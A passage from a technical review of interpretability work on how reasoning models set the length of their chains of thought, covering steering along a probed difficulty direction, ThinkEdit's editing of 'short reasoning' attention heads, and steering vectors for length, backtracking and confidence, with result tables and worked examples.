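| $\alpha$ | Length, difficulty | Length, random | Length, orthogonal | Correlation, difficulty | Correlation, random | Correlation, orthogonal |
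|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 39,490 | 40,248 | 38,197 | 0.420 | 0.351 | 0.441 |
| −2 | 40,245 | 40,376 | 40,976 | 0.435 | 0.380 | 0.320 |
| −1 | 39,118 | 40,468 | 41,226 | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.408 |
| −0.5 | 40,386 | 40,622 | 38,913 | 0.355 | 0.366 | 0.490 |
| 0 | 39,279 | 40,531 | 38,894 | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 39,506 | 39,596 | 39,320 | 0.471 | 0.434 | 0.465 |
| 1 | 38,338 | 40,906 | 40,140 | 0.458 | 0.380 | 0.336 |
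| 2 | 38,969 | 39,952 | 39,564 | 0.405 | 0.256 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 39,942 | 40,188 | 39,632 | 0.355 | 0.318 | 0.451 |

The lengths are average reasoning tokens, and the correlations are between difficulty and corrected directness. Neither rises or falls steadily with $\alpha$ for any direction. Average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens, and the two largest averages, 41,226 and 40,976, both came from the orthogonal control.

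### What the zero-strength runs show

At $\alpha = 0$ nothing is added, so the three conditions differ only by sampling, yet their correlations are 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. That spread of 0.20 is wider than the range for the difficulty direction across all nine values of $\alpha$ (0.355 to 0.526). A straight line fitted to the difficulty direction's nine correlations has a margin of error of about 0.13 for the change between $\alpha = -3$ and $\alpha = +3$, a third of the correlation. The test could therefore have missed a substantial effect on path geometry.

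The description of the steering test doesn't say how many problems were used, but the noise suggests a smaller sample than in the main study. In the main study, Gjølbye and colleagues used all 500 Codeforces problems and repeatedly drew five of the 30 runs for each problem. 95% of the resulting correlations fell between 0.37 and 0.49. Two of the three correlations at zero steering strength are outside that range.

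Reasoning length is much less noisy relative to the effects one would look for. The averages at zero strength differ by 1,637 tokens, or about 4%. A straight line fitted to the nine lengths for the difficulty direction falls by about 500 tokens between strengths −3 and +3, with a margin of error of about 1,700. Under the control hypothesis, length should rise, but these data make a rise of more than about 3% unlikely. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, the same model's reasoning on science questions was about eight times as long at the highest steering strength as at the lowest. An effect a tenth as large would have been obvious here.

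The paper lists a maximum of 32,768 tokens per response, yet every average length in the steering table is higher than that. The steering runs may have had a higher limit, or the lengths may not be in tokens. If they are in characters, the chains were about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, and the percentage changes still mean roughly the same thing.

A higher limit would be more worrying, because runs that reach it can't get any longer. Suppose the limit was 65,536 tokens and half the runs hit it. The other half would then average about 13,500 tokens, and making them 10% longer would raise the overall average by only 1.7%, well within the noise. Gjølbye and colleagues report that few responses were cut off in the main study but give no such figure for the steering runs.

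The paper also doesn't report accuracy at each steering strength. A change in accuracy would at least have shown that steering affected the model's behaviour. The difficulty direction and both controls appear to have had no effect, and the test includes no direction known to work at this layer and strength.

Jayabahu and Adeleke changed this model's reasoning length by steering a single layer, but they used a different vector and may have used a different dose and layer. Gjølbye and colleagues identify their layer only as the "target layer". The correlations in the erasure test match those for layer 13 of the model's 28, counting from zero, so that was probably the layer they used.

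### How large the push was

If the probe's readings are normally distributed, adding three standard deviations would raise the difficulty reading of an average problem above that of about 99.9% of problems. A model that relied on this reading should have responded to such a large change.

The push may have been a small change to the residual stream. If the training data varied equally in all 3,584 directions, one standard deviation along $\hat{d}$ would be $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 1.7%, of the typical distance between a problem's state and the average state. The strongest push would be 5% of that distance. The percentage would probably be lower for individual tokens, because their states vary more than states averaged over runs. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

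Steering that works in other studies often uses larger pushes. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set the strength as a fraction of each token's norm and try values up to the full norm. Jayabahu first tried pushes of up to about 8.5% of the median norm, then extended the range sixteenfold. In one Gemma-2-9B experiment, pushing by 34% of the norm in one direction instead of the other changed the rate of truthful answers by 45 percentage points. These figures don't transfer directly to a different model and task, but a null result at around 5% doesn't rule out an effect at 30%.

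Since Sheng and colleagues steered every layer, the two experiments differ in dose as well as in whether the direction contains length.

### Good for reading, poor for steering

The way Gjølbye and colleagues built the direction may also have made it weak. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can come to rely on directions that the model doesn't use. Along a principal component of the activations with variance $\sigma_v^2$, a ridge probe's weight is

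$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}_v$ is the component's covariance with the label and $n$ is the number of examples. When $\lambda$ is small, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a slight, accidental covariance.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of well-known people in Llama-2-7B. An unregularised probe fitted the years far better than a ridge probe, with an error of 0.067 compared with 0.251. They then took the value along each probe's direction from one person and inserted it while the model processed another, to see whether the predicted decade of birth would change to match. The unregularised direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while the ridge direction reduced it to 7.1. They recommend choosing $\lambda$ by the effect of the intervention. Gjølbye and colleagues used ridge regression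 but chose $\lambda$ by how well the probe predicted.

Dividing the weights by $s$ can add to the problem. Suppose two coordinates predict difficulty equally well and both have a weight of 1 after rescaling, but the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second 0.1. Dividing the weights by these standard deviations gives (0.1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. One standard deviation along this direction is about 0.14. Adding that much moves the second coordinate by 1.4 of its standard deviations and the first by about 0.00014 of its own. If later layers use the first coordinate to represent difficulty, steering will have almost no effect on them, even if it changes the probe's output a lot. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports the same pattern for features that only the probe uses.

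*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference in means a pattern. The filter is the best direction for reading a concept, while the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the corresponding pattern. In the example, this turns (0.1, 10) into (10, 0.1), which points mostly along the first coordinate instead of the second.

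Patterns do seem to steer better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from a probe to the difference in means in three chat models, adjusting the strength so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for reading was. They did not test difficulty, but Sheng and colleagues steered with a difference in means and Gjølbye and colleagues with a probe, so the type of direction could explain part of the disagreement between their results.

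The difference in means is more exposed to confounds. Xenos and colleagues skewed their training examples so that about 90% came from one group of topics. The resulting steering vector, a variant of the difference in means, had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Deleting the topic component restored the score. Deleting the length component from the hard-minus-easy vector in the same way would test a length-adjusted direction without relying on probe weights.

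Jayabahu's experiments suggest that separating a property from a confound can itself weaken steering. The model had to tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and lie about it to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies couldn't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two were always the same in those conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the true bit perfectly, but steering along its direction usually had less effect on the model's answers. At the steering strength where the ally-only direction changed the rate of truthful answers by 45 points, the better probe's direction changed it by 12.5. Similarly, much of the effect of steering along a difficulty direction may come from the length-related part that regression removes.

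### What Gjølbye and colleagues conclude

Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the four tests are jointly inconsistent with a causal role for the linearly readable difficulty direction. They call the direction "oblique" to the model's computation, a term they take from *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2024), where it describes activity at a large angle to the directions a network's output depends on. Their main concern is path geometry, and elsewhere in the paper they say more cautiously that the interventions did not identify the difficulty direction as a way to control it, and that difficulty might be encoded nonlinearly.

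The evidence on reasoning length comes from one 7B model on competitive programming problems, with one linear direction added at one layer. Within those limits, it shows that a direction can carry readable information about difficulty even though moving the model three standard deviations along it leaves reasoning length unchanged. This does not overturn the positive result from Sheng and colleagues, whose vector contained length and whose push was probably much larger. If difficulty affects the model through intended length, regressing length out may also have removed the effect the test was meant to detect.

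Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that reasoning training causes difficulty encoding and the change in path geometry independently. But their probe results give little reason to think it causes the encoding. On programming problems, difficulty was easier to read during generation in the ordinary models than in the reasoning models built from them. On the logic puzzles, probes explained 36% to 50% of the variance in the ordinary models and 16% to 33% in the reasoning models.

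## Editing the attention heads that favour short reasoning

Whereas Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to difficulty, Sun and colleagues looked for heads that push the model towards short reasoning, then edited those heads' weights to remove this effect. Their method, ThinkEdit, uses no difficulty labels. In three of DeepSeek's distilled models, editing about 2% of the heads raised accuracy by 2.43 points on average and changed average reasoning length by only a few percent. Nearly half of the accuracy gain comes from one small model on one multiple-choice test, where the unedited model sometimes ignored the answer format.

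### Are very short chains less accurate?

Sun and colleagues plotted accuracy over all responses up to a given length and found that very short chains were less accurate, by about 20 points on MATH level 5. This is unexpected if models write more on harder problems, because their shortest chains should then come from easy problems and usually be right. Accuracy also declined once they included chains of more than about 2,000 tokens, as one would expect.

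In their tables, though, very short chains are a weakness only on some benchmarks and in some models. Across three models and five benchmarks, accuracy on the shortest 5% of responses was lower than the model's overall accuracy in six of the 15 cases and higher in nine. On level 5 problems, the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 78.6% of its shortest chains right, compared with 85.5% overall. The distilled 1.5B model got 91.5% of its shortest chains right, compared with 75.5% overall.

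These comparisons also mix different questions. Misreading a question may cause a model to produce both a short reasoning chain and a wrong answer. Intervening on length can help separate the effect of length from the effect of misreading.

### A direction from long and short chains

Sun and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 training problems from GSM8K. They put reasoning chains of more than 1,000 tokens in one group and chains of fewer than 100 in the other, and discarded the rest. They then ran each remaining problem and its chain through the model again and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in the chain. The length direction $v$ is the mean for the long group minus the mean for the short group. They calculated it twice in every layer, once after the attention step and once after the MLP.

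These activations come from the chain itself, unlike Sheng and colleagues', so $v$ includes everything that differs between the two kinds of text, such as token position. The average token is about 600 tokens from the start in a 1,200-token chain and about 40 in an 80-token chain.

The shorter reasoning also differs in style. In one example, the distilled Llama model had to work out what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop. When the researchers steered it towards short reasoning, its chain of thought became a plan with almost no arithmetic, listing steps such as finding the number of students in contemporary dance, then the number in jazz. The model did the calculation in its final answer and got it right. Reasoning length doesn't include the final answer, so moving the arithmetic there reduces the measured length.

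The opening word seems to help set this style. When Liu and colleagues changed it to "First" in the same Llama model's long-style chains on GSM8K, the remaining reasoning fell from 1,348 tokens to 666, while accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.9%. A vector that separates long from short chains may therefore partly separate two ways of writing, thinking aloud and listing steps.

### Steering by model and dataset

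Before editing any weights, Sun and colleagues steered with these vectors by adding $\alpha v$ at every layer, with $\alpha$ between −0.08 and 0.08. They tested the attention and MLP versions separately on 200 GSM8K test problems and 140 level 5 problems from MATH, 20 from each of seven subjects. When a chain reached the limit of 8,192 tokens on GSM8K or 16,384 on MATH, they told the model to give its answer immediately.

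| Model | GSM8K, towards long | GSM8K, towards short | MATH level 5, towards long | MATH level 5, towards short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy down about 10 points | Accuracy down | No clear trend | Accuracy down |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Accuracy up about 10 points | Accuracy down | No clear trend | Accuracy down |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Accuracy up | Accuracy down | No clear trend | Accuracy down |

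Reasoning length changed in the intended direction in all three models and on both datasets. The vectors came from school word problems but also affected reasoning length on level 5 problems, so they are not specific to school word problems. A moderate push towards long reasoning sometimes improved accuracy on level 5, but a strong one often reduced it.

The loss of accuracy under negative steering is the main evidence that short reasoning itself causes errors. This evidence is limited because the experiment has no matched control, and a random vector of the same size might also reduce accuracy. The length result is more convincing, because a random vector would be less likely to lengthen reasoning with one sign and shorten it with the other in all three models.

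Sun and colleagues steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, using the MLP vectors with $\alpha$ = 1 or −1. The middle layers had the largest effect on both length and accuracy. The comparison is rough because the vectors differ in size from layer to layer.

A middle layer can pass information to later positions through attention, unlike the last-layer heads that Lee and colleagues scaled. It could therefore carry a plan for the whole chain, a writing style or a signal to stop.

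### Ranking the heads

The next step looks for the heads that write along this direction. Sun and colleagues considered only attention heads, because attention moves information between tokens. Let $C_h$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream at a given token. The ranking takes three steps:

1. Average $C_h$ over all the tokens in each short chain, then over all the short chains. Call the result $\bar C_h$.
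2. Scale the layer's length direction after attention to length 1. Call it $\hat v$. It points towards long reasoning, so $-\hat v$ points towards short.
3. Measure how far the head's average contribution goes towards short:

$$s_h = -\,\bar C_h \cdot \hat v$$

If $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and a head contributes (−4, −2) on average, the dot product is −2.4 − 1.6 = −4, so the head's score is 4. Sun and colleagues call the 2% of heads with the highest scores "short reasoning heads". Most of them are in the middle layers. The distilled Llama model has 1,024 heads, so 2% is about 20.

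The score uses only the short chains. Suppose head A contributes −4 along $\hat v$ in both short and long chains, while head B contributes −3 in short chains and +3 in long ones. A ranks higher, although only B's contribution differs between short and long chains. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their difficulty heads on the difference between two groups. ThinkEdit could do the same by subtracting each head's average contribution in long chains from its contribution in short ones.

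A head can also score highly just because its output is large. The same group later tested a similar score in another editing method, *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026). When they ranked components without adjusting for output size, the edited Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 21 tokens and got almost every question wrong. They attribute this to layers with large activations dominating the edit. ThinkEdit might not fail in the same way, because it uses the score only to choose heads, whereas Steer2Edit also uses it to set the strength of each edit.

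### What the projection removes

ThinkEdit then replaces the output matrix $W_o$ of each selected head with $W_o(I - \hat v\hat v^\top)$. Sun and colleagues write $-\hat v$ instead of $\hat v$ because they want to remove the push towards short reasoning, but the two minus signs cancel, so removing the "short" direction is the same operation as removing the "long" one.

Two dimensions are enough to show what this does. With $\hat v$ = (0.6, 0.8),

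$$I - \hat v\hat v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Take a head with two internal values and the output matrix

$$W_o = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & -2 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At a token where the internal values are (1, 0), the head writes the first row, (−4, −2). Its component along $\hat v$ is −4, a push towards short reasoning. At a token where they are (0, 1), the head writes the second row, (5, 0), whose component is +3, a push towards long reasoning. Multiplying $W_o$ by the projection matrix gives

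$$W_o' = \begin{pmatrix} -1.6 & 1.2 \\ 3.2 & -2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows now have zero component along $\hat v$. For the first row, −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. Their components perpendicular to $\hat v$ are unchanged.

| Internal values | Written before | Along $\hat v$ before | Written after | Along $\hat v$ after | Shift caused by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−4, −2) | −4 (short) | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | 4 towards long |
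| (0, 1) | (5, 0) | +3 (long) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | 3 towards short |

At the second token, the edit moves the residual stream towards shorter reasoning. Editing $W_o$ alone cannot remove only the pushes towards shorter reasoning, because the head's output is linear in its internal values. If the values (1, 0) produce a push of −4, then (−1, 0) must produce +4, and an edit that sets one push to zero also sets the other to zero.

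If the head usually pushes towards short reasoning, the edit still favours longer reasoning on average across tokens. Suppose the head pushes by 4 towards short at 80% of tokens and by 3 towards long at the other 20%. Its average push is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 towards short, so the edit shifts the stream by an average of 2.6 towards long. This average acts as a constant shift, like ordinary steering. The rest of the edit's effect varies with the text the model is processing, which is why Sun and colleagues call the edit input-dependent.

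The edit is permanent, so it also affects how the model processes the question and generates its final answer. The other 98% of heads and all the MLPs can still write along the length direction, so the edit doesn't erase it from the model.

### Accuracy and length after the edit

Sun and colleagues ran each test ten times, with at most 16,384 tokens of reasoning and no instruction to reason step by step. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, before and after the edit. The second column covers elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, the only multiple-choice test of the five.

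| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.80 → 93.50 | 95.08 → 96.53 | 96.32 → 96.50 | 90.25 → 91.15 | 91.48 → 91.78 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.26 → 88.97 | 96.01 → 96.08 | 93.46 → 94.12 | 85.49 → 85.91 | 87.26 → 87.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.15 → 83.34 | 68.52 → 86.24 | 93.00 → 93.89 | 75.48 → 74.94 | 82.22 → 82.74 |

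Fourteen of the 15 results improved, and the average gain was 2.43 points. The gains are very uneven. The 1.5B model's gain of 17.72 points on MMLU makes up 49% of the total gain, and without it the average is 1.34 points. GSM8K, which supplied the problems for the length direction, accounts for another 37%. On the nine MATH results, the average gain is only 0.41 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

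Average reasoning length rose by 3.5% in the 14B model and 3.6% in the 8B model, but fell by 6.7% in the 1.5B model. The shortest chains did get longer. The next table shows the shortest 5% of responses on two benchmarks before and after the edit.

| Model | Level 5 tokens | Level 5 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 629 → 699 | 89.4% → 95.8% | 199 → 270 | 86.4% → 89.6% |
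| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 618 → 791 | 78.6% → 95.6% | 160 → 305 | 82.0% → 92.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 805 → 818 | 91.5% → 93.8% | 250 → 435 | 82.4% → 92.8% |

Across the five benchmarks, accuracy on the shortest 5% of reasoning chains rose by an average of 5.44 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the edit lengthens chains that were too short without lengthening those that were already long.

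One example shows how this could work. The task is to count the handshakes among three teams of four curlers when each player shakes hands three times with each opponent and once with each teammate. The unedited model reached 90 in a short chain of thought, then calculated a different wrong answer, 306, in its response because it counted handshakes between teams twice. The edited model also started with a mistake, but it kept checking, noticed the double counting and reached the correct answer, 162.

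### Did the edit fix the short answers?

The 5.44-point figure is hard to interpret because the shortest 5% of responses can cover different questions before and after the edit. Suppose the edit only lengthens a few short, wrong answers, which stay wrong. Correct answers to easier questions then replace them in the shortest 5%, so accuracy on the shortest responses rises even though the model hasn't solved anything new.

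The Llama model's results on level 5 suggest that this happened to some extent. A gain of 17 points on 5% of responses should raise overall accuracy by 0.85 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.42, so accuracy on the other 95% must have fallen slightly. The same happened on MATH500, where the shortest 5% should have contributed 0.54 points but the overall gain was 0.34. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are not evidence that the improvement on short responses extended to the rest of the benchmark. Comparing the answers to each question before and after the edit, and counting how many short, wrong answers became correct, would settle the matter.

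On GSM8K, most of the gain came from responses outside the shortest fifth. The 14B model's accuracy rose by 0.31 points on the shortest 5% of responses and by 3.19 points on the shortest 20%, so the shortest fifth contributed about 0.64 points of the overall 2.70-point gain. Sun and colleagues' explanation could still hold, because short chains are common on GSM8K. The shortest fifth averaged just 99 tokens before the edit, so many of the other chains may also have been too short.

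Some of the largest gain, which the 1.5B model made on MMLU, may come from answers that the model could already work out but didn't present in the required form. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the unedited model sometimes gave an answer directly instead of choosing one of the options. The edited model followed the format more reliably. On the shortest 5% of these responses, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 77.2%. The chains grew by only 14 tokens, from 62 to 76, which leaves little room for more reasoning but is enough to compare a result with the options.

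Sun and colleagues suggest that the edit improves instruction-following as well as reasoning. They may be right, but then the heads do more than shorten reasoning, and an accuracy gain can't show that additional thinking helped. Scoring the content of the answers separately from their format would show how much of the gain comes from better mathematics.

### The published version

Those results come from an earlier version of the paper. Sun and colleagues published a later version in November 2025 at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. In that version, they edit about 4% of heads, or 0.2% of the model's parameters, and report an average gain of 3.34 points overall and 6.39 points on short responses.

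The model card *ThinkEdit-deepseek-qwen-32b* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives detailed results for the 4% edit and adds results for the distilled 32B model. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.97 → 95.25 | 95.93 → 98.02 | 96.41 → 96.02 | 91.27 → 91.31 | 91.62 → 91.60 |
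| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.80 → 93.78 | 95.08 → 96.56 | 96.32 → 96.38 | 90.25 → 91.03 | 91.48 → 91.92 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.26 → 89.44 | 96.01 → 96.19 | 93.46 → 94.44 | 85.49 → 86.49 | 87.26 → 88.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.15 → 84.56 | 68.52 → 90.66 | 93.00 → 93.66 | 75.48 → 75.05 | 82.22 → 82.24 |

The 20 gains in this table average 2.4 points, compared with the published 3.34, and the corresponding gains on the shortest 5% of responses average 5.3, compared with the published 6.39. The published averages may cover a different set of models or benchmarks. The card's short-response results for the edited Llama model are also identical to those for the 2% version, although the model's overall results changed, so the short-response figures are probably left over from the earlier edit.

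The pattern is the same as before. The 32B model improved by about two points on GSM8K and MMLU, but little or not at all on the three MATH sets. On MATH level 5, its accuracy on the shortest 5% of responses rose from 93.0% to 98.0%, but its overall accuracy rose by only 0.04 points.

Doubling the share of edited heads from 2% to 4% added little in the three models with results for both. On GSM8K, editing the first 2% raised accuracy by 2.7, 6.7 and 4.2 points in the 14B, 8B and 1.5B models, and editing the next 2% added 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 points. This supports the ranking of heads, because the top heads should matter most if the ranking is good. But any edit that switches the model to a more careful writing style might also stop helping after the switch, whichever heads it changed.

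### No random heads, and no MLP neurons

The 2% version has no matched control that applies the same edit to randomly chosen heads. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) sets the outputs of selected heads to zero and compares the damage with that from removing random sets of heads.

For ThinkEdit, the random heads should come from the same layers as the selected heads, as in one of Huang's comparisons, and should write along $\hat v$ about as strongly. Editing the heads with the lowest scores, which push most strongly towards long reasoning, would be an even better test. If heads that write along $\hat v$ control reasoning length, removing the contribution of these lowest-scoring heads should make chains shorter.

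A second control would remove a different direction from the same heads, one along which they write equally strongly. This would show whether the effect depends on the length direction or whether any comparable disturbance of these heads would produce it. The control is worth running because the MMLU result shows that the edit changed something other than length.

The method also can't show that attention heads matter more than the rest of the network, because Sun and colleagues never edited the MLPs. In *Steer2Edit*, the same group edited both attention heads and MLPs in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, to shorten their reasoning. They again used GSM8K and built the direction from the shortest and longest 5% of chains.

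This method can strengthen or weaken a component's output along the direction instead of only deleting it. If $c$ is what the component writes along $\hat v$, the edit changes it to

$$c' = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{k}\right)c$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit and $k$ measures how strongly the component's weights write along $\hat v$. With $\lambda = -k$, the output along $\hat v$ is zero, which is ThinkEdit's projection. With $\lambda = k$, it doubles. Either way, the edit treats pushes towards short and long reasoning alike.

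The best edits for shortening reasoning changed many MLP neurons across the network, and attention heads contributed little. Editing only the MLP neurons shortened reasoning smoothly without much loss of accuracy. Editing only the heads had little effect, so little in Qwen3-4B that the researchers left them out of the final search. For safety and truthfulness, by contrast, a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

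This makes it less likely that a small set of heads controls reasoning length in general, but it doesn't directly contradict ThinkEdit, because the models are different and shortening long chains may not be the reverse of lengthening short ones. Perhaps the heads that ThinkEdit edits mainly affect whether the distilled models list steps or think aloud, while the amount of checking in a long chain depends on computation throughout the network.

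### Length labels and difficulty

Sun and colleagues sorted responses by length alone, so their steering results show that a direction can change reasoning length without anyone labelling questions as hard or easy. The separate-signals hypothesis predicts this, but the control hypothesis is also consistent with it because the long and short responses came from different questions. If GSM8K's harder questions produced most of the long responses, subtracting the two groups' averages would have given a length direction that also partly represents difficulty.

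One could remove the effect of question difficulty from the direction by sampling many responses to each question, subtracting the average activation for the short chains from the average for the long ones, and averaging these differences over questions. Each subtraction would compare responses to the same question, so difficulty would be equal on both sides. If ThinkEdit selected the same heads with this direction, question difficulty could not explain the selection.

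## Directions for length, backtracking and confidence that use no difficulty labels

ThinkEdit's length direction may partly encode difficulty because its long and short chains came from different questions. Other researchers compared a long and a short answer to the same question, which cancels out the question's difficulty, and their vectors still changed reasoning length a lot. Steering along directions for backtracking and confidence also changes reasoning length. The confidence experiments are the most informative about how a chain ends, because steering that starts thousands of tokens into the reasoning still shortens it.

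### Long and short answers to the same question

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, built a vector from a short and a long answer to a single question, "1 + 1 =". The short answer gives the sum as two, with a remark about binary and other contexts. The long answer goes through apples, binary numbers and sets of books before reaching the same result. They subtracted the activations for the long answer from those for the short one, then added multiples of the difference to DeepSeek's distilled 7B model while it solved 20 GSM8K problems, five times each.

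Steering could make the average response shorter or longer. At a coefficient of −2, which steers towards long reasoning, the model repeated its solutions and ran past the limit of 3,000 tokens, so some of the extra length came from degraded output. Wang and colleagues say accuracy held up but give no figures.

This vector comes from only one question, so it can't contain a difference between hard and easy questions, but it could contain a difference in how hard the question seems. In the long answer, 1 + 1 is worked through like a puzzle, and a model that reads it may represent the problem as harder than it is.

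Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used 50 questions from the benchmark they were testing. The reasoning model wrote a long chain $l_i$ for each question $q_i$, and GPT-4o wrote a short one, $s_i$, with as little English as possible. They ran both through the reasoning model, recorded the residual stream at the last token and averaged the differences:

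$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(q_i, s_i) - h(q_i, l_i)\right)$$

They added a multiple of $v$ at one layer for every token the model generated.

| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning tokens | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 3,984 → 1,543 | −61% | 88.8% → 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,080 → 536 | −50% | 88.6% → 88.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 3,554 → 2,353 | −34% | 89.2% → 89.2% |
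| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 2,610 → 850 | −67% | 89.1% → 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 4,508 → 2,222 | −51% | 93.8% → 94.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 1,530 → 830 | −46% | 96.5% → 96.4% |

These reductions are large, with almost no loss of accuracy, and the vector hardly depends on the benchmark. In the distilled 7B model, the vectors from MATH500 and GSM8K had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Steering on MATH500 with the GSM8K vector gave 1,631 tokens, compared with 1,543 with the MATH500 vector. Stronger steering kept shortening the reasoning but eventually reduced accuracy.

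The vector also reflects which model wrote the text, because GPT-4o wrote all the short chains and the reasoning model wrote all the long ones. That shared difference could explain part of the high cosine similarity. Instructing the model to use at most five words per step had a similar effect in some cases, cutting the 7B model's GSM8K reasoning to 550 tokens with 87.9% accuracy. In QwQ-32B, some of the reduction probably comes from runaway responses, since Azizi and colleagues found that many of its longest responses exceeded the token limit or kept switching approaches.

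Their rule for choosing the steering strength gives a clue to how the vector works. It limits how far steering may change the next-token distribution, measured by the KL divergence $\varepsilon$. For small pushes, the largest allowed strength is about

$$\gamma_{\max} \approx \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

where $a$ is the size of the change in the logits per unit of steering. With their value of $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, the logits as a whole change by at most 0.063. The end-of-thinking logit can then move by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.063$, or 0.09, relative to any other. If the model had a small, constant chance of stopping, this would shorten its chains by about 9%, far less than the 34% to 67% in the table. Unless the real changes exceeded the limit, most of the effect must build up as the model writes more tersely and then continues from its own terse text.

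A difference in means can also contain a lot of noise. If each of 3,584 coordinates had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, subtracting the averages of two groups of 50 would leave a noise vector of length $\sqrt{3584 \times 2/50}$, or about 12. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes Manifold Steering, a method that Huang and colleagues (not the Huang who studied head ablations) designed to remove such noise. They found that overthinking lies on a low-dimensional surface in activation space, and they project the steering vector onto it. For a flat surface, the projection is $v' = UU^\top v$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the surface. For example, projecting (3, 4, 12) onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (3, 4, 0).

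### Backtracking and uncertainty

Other vectors target the model's behaviour during reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues generated 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and collected the distilled models' responses. They had GPT-4o label the passages where the model abandoned its approach (backtracking) or expressed uncertainty. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They chose the layer by estimating where adding the vector would change the next-token distribution most, excluding early layers that mainly represent individual tokens.

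They then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks, limiting responses to 1,000 tokens and measuring the share of tokens that showed each behaviour. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of backtracking and subtracting it reduced that share, and the uncertainty vector worked the same way. A model can backtrack in a larger share of its text without writing more, so this experiment doesn't show how the vectors affect reasoning length.

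Finding the right passages is difficult. SEAL, an earlier steering method, looks for paragraphs containing words such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 541 points found this way. They cut the chain off just before each point and let the model continue ten times. At 93.3% of the points, the model produced the behaviour fewer than eight times out of ten, their threshold for reliability. On average, it produced the behaviour 16.7% of the time.

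They model the activation at such a point as

$$h = z\,\delta + \mu + \epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the behaviour's direction, $\mu$ depends on the context, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $z$ is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 if it isn't. If $z$ is 1 with probability 0.167, the average contains only a sixth of $\delta$. Keeping only the reliable points makes this signal about five or six times as strong. But it leaves only about 36 of the 541 points, which increases the noise in the average by a factor of about 3.9. By this estimate, the ratio of signal to noise improves by only 20% to 50%.

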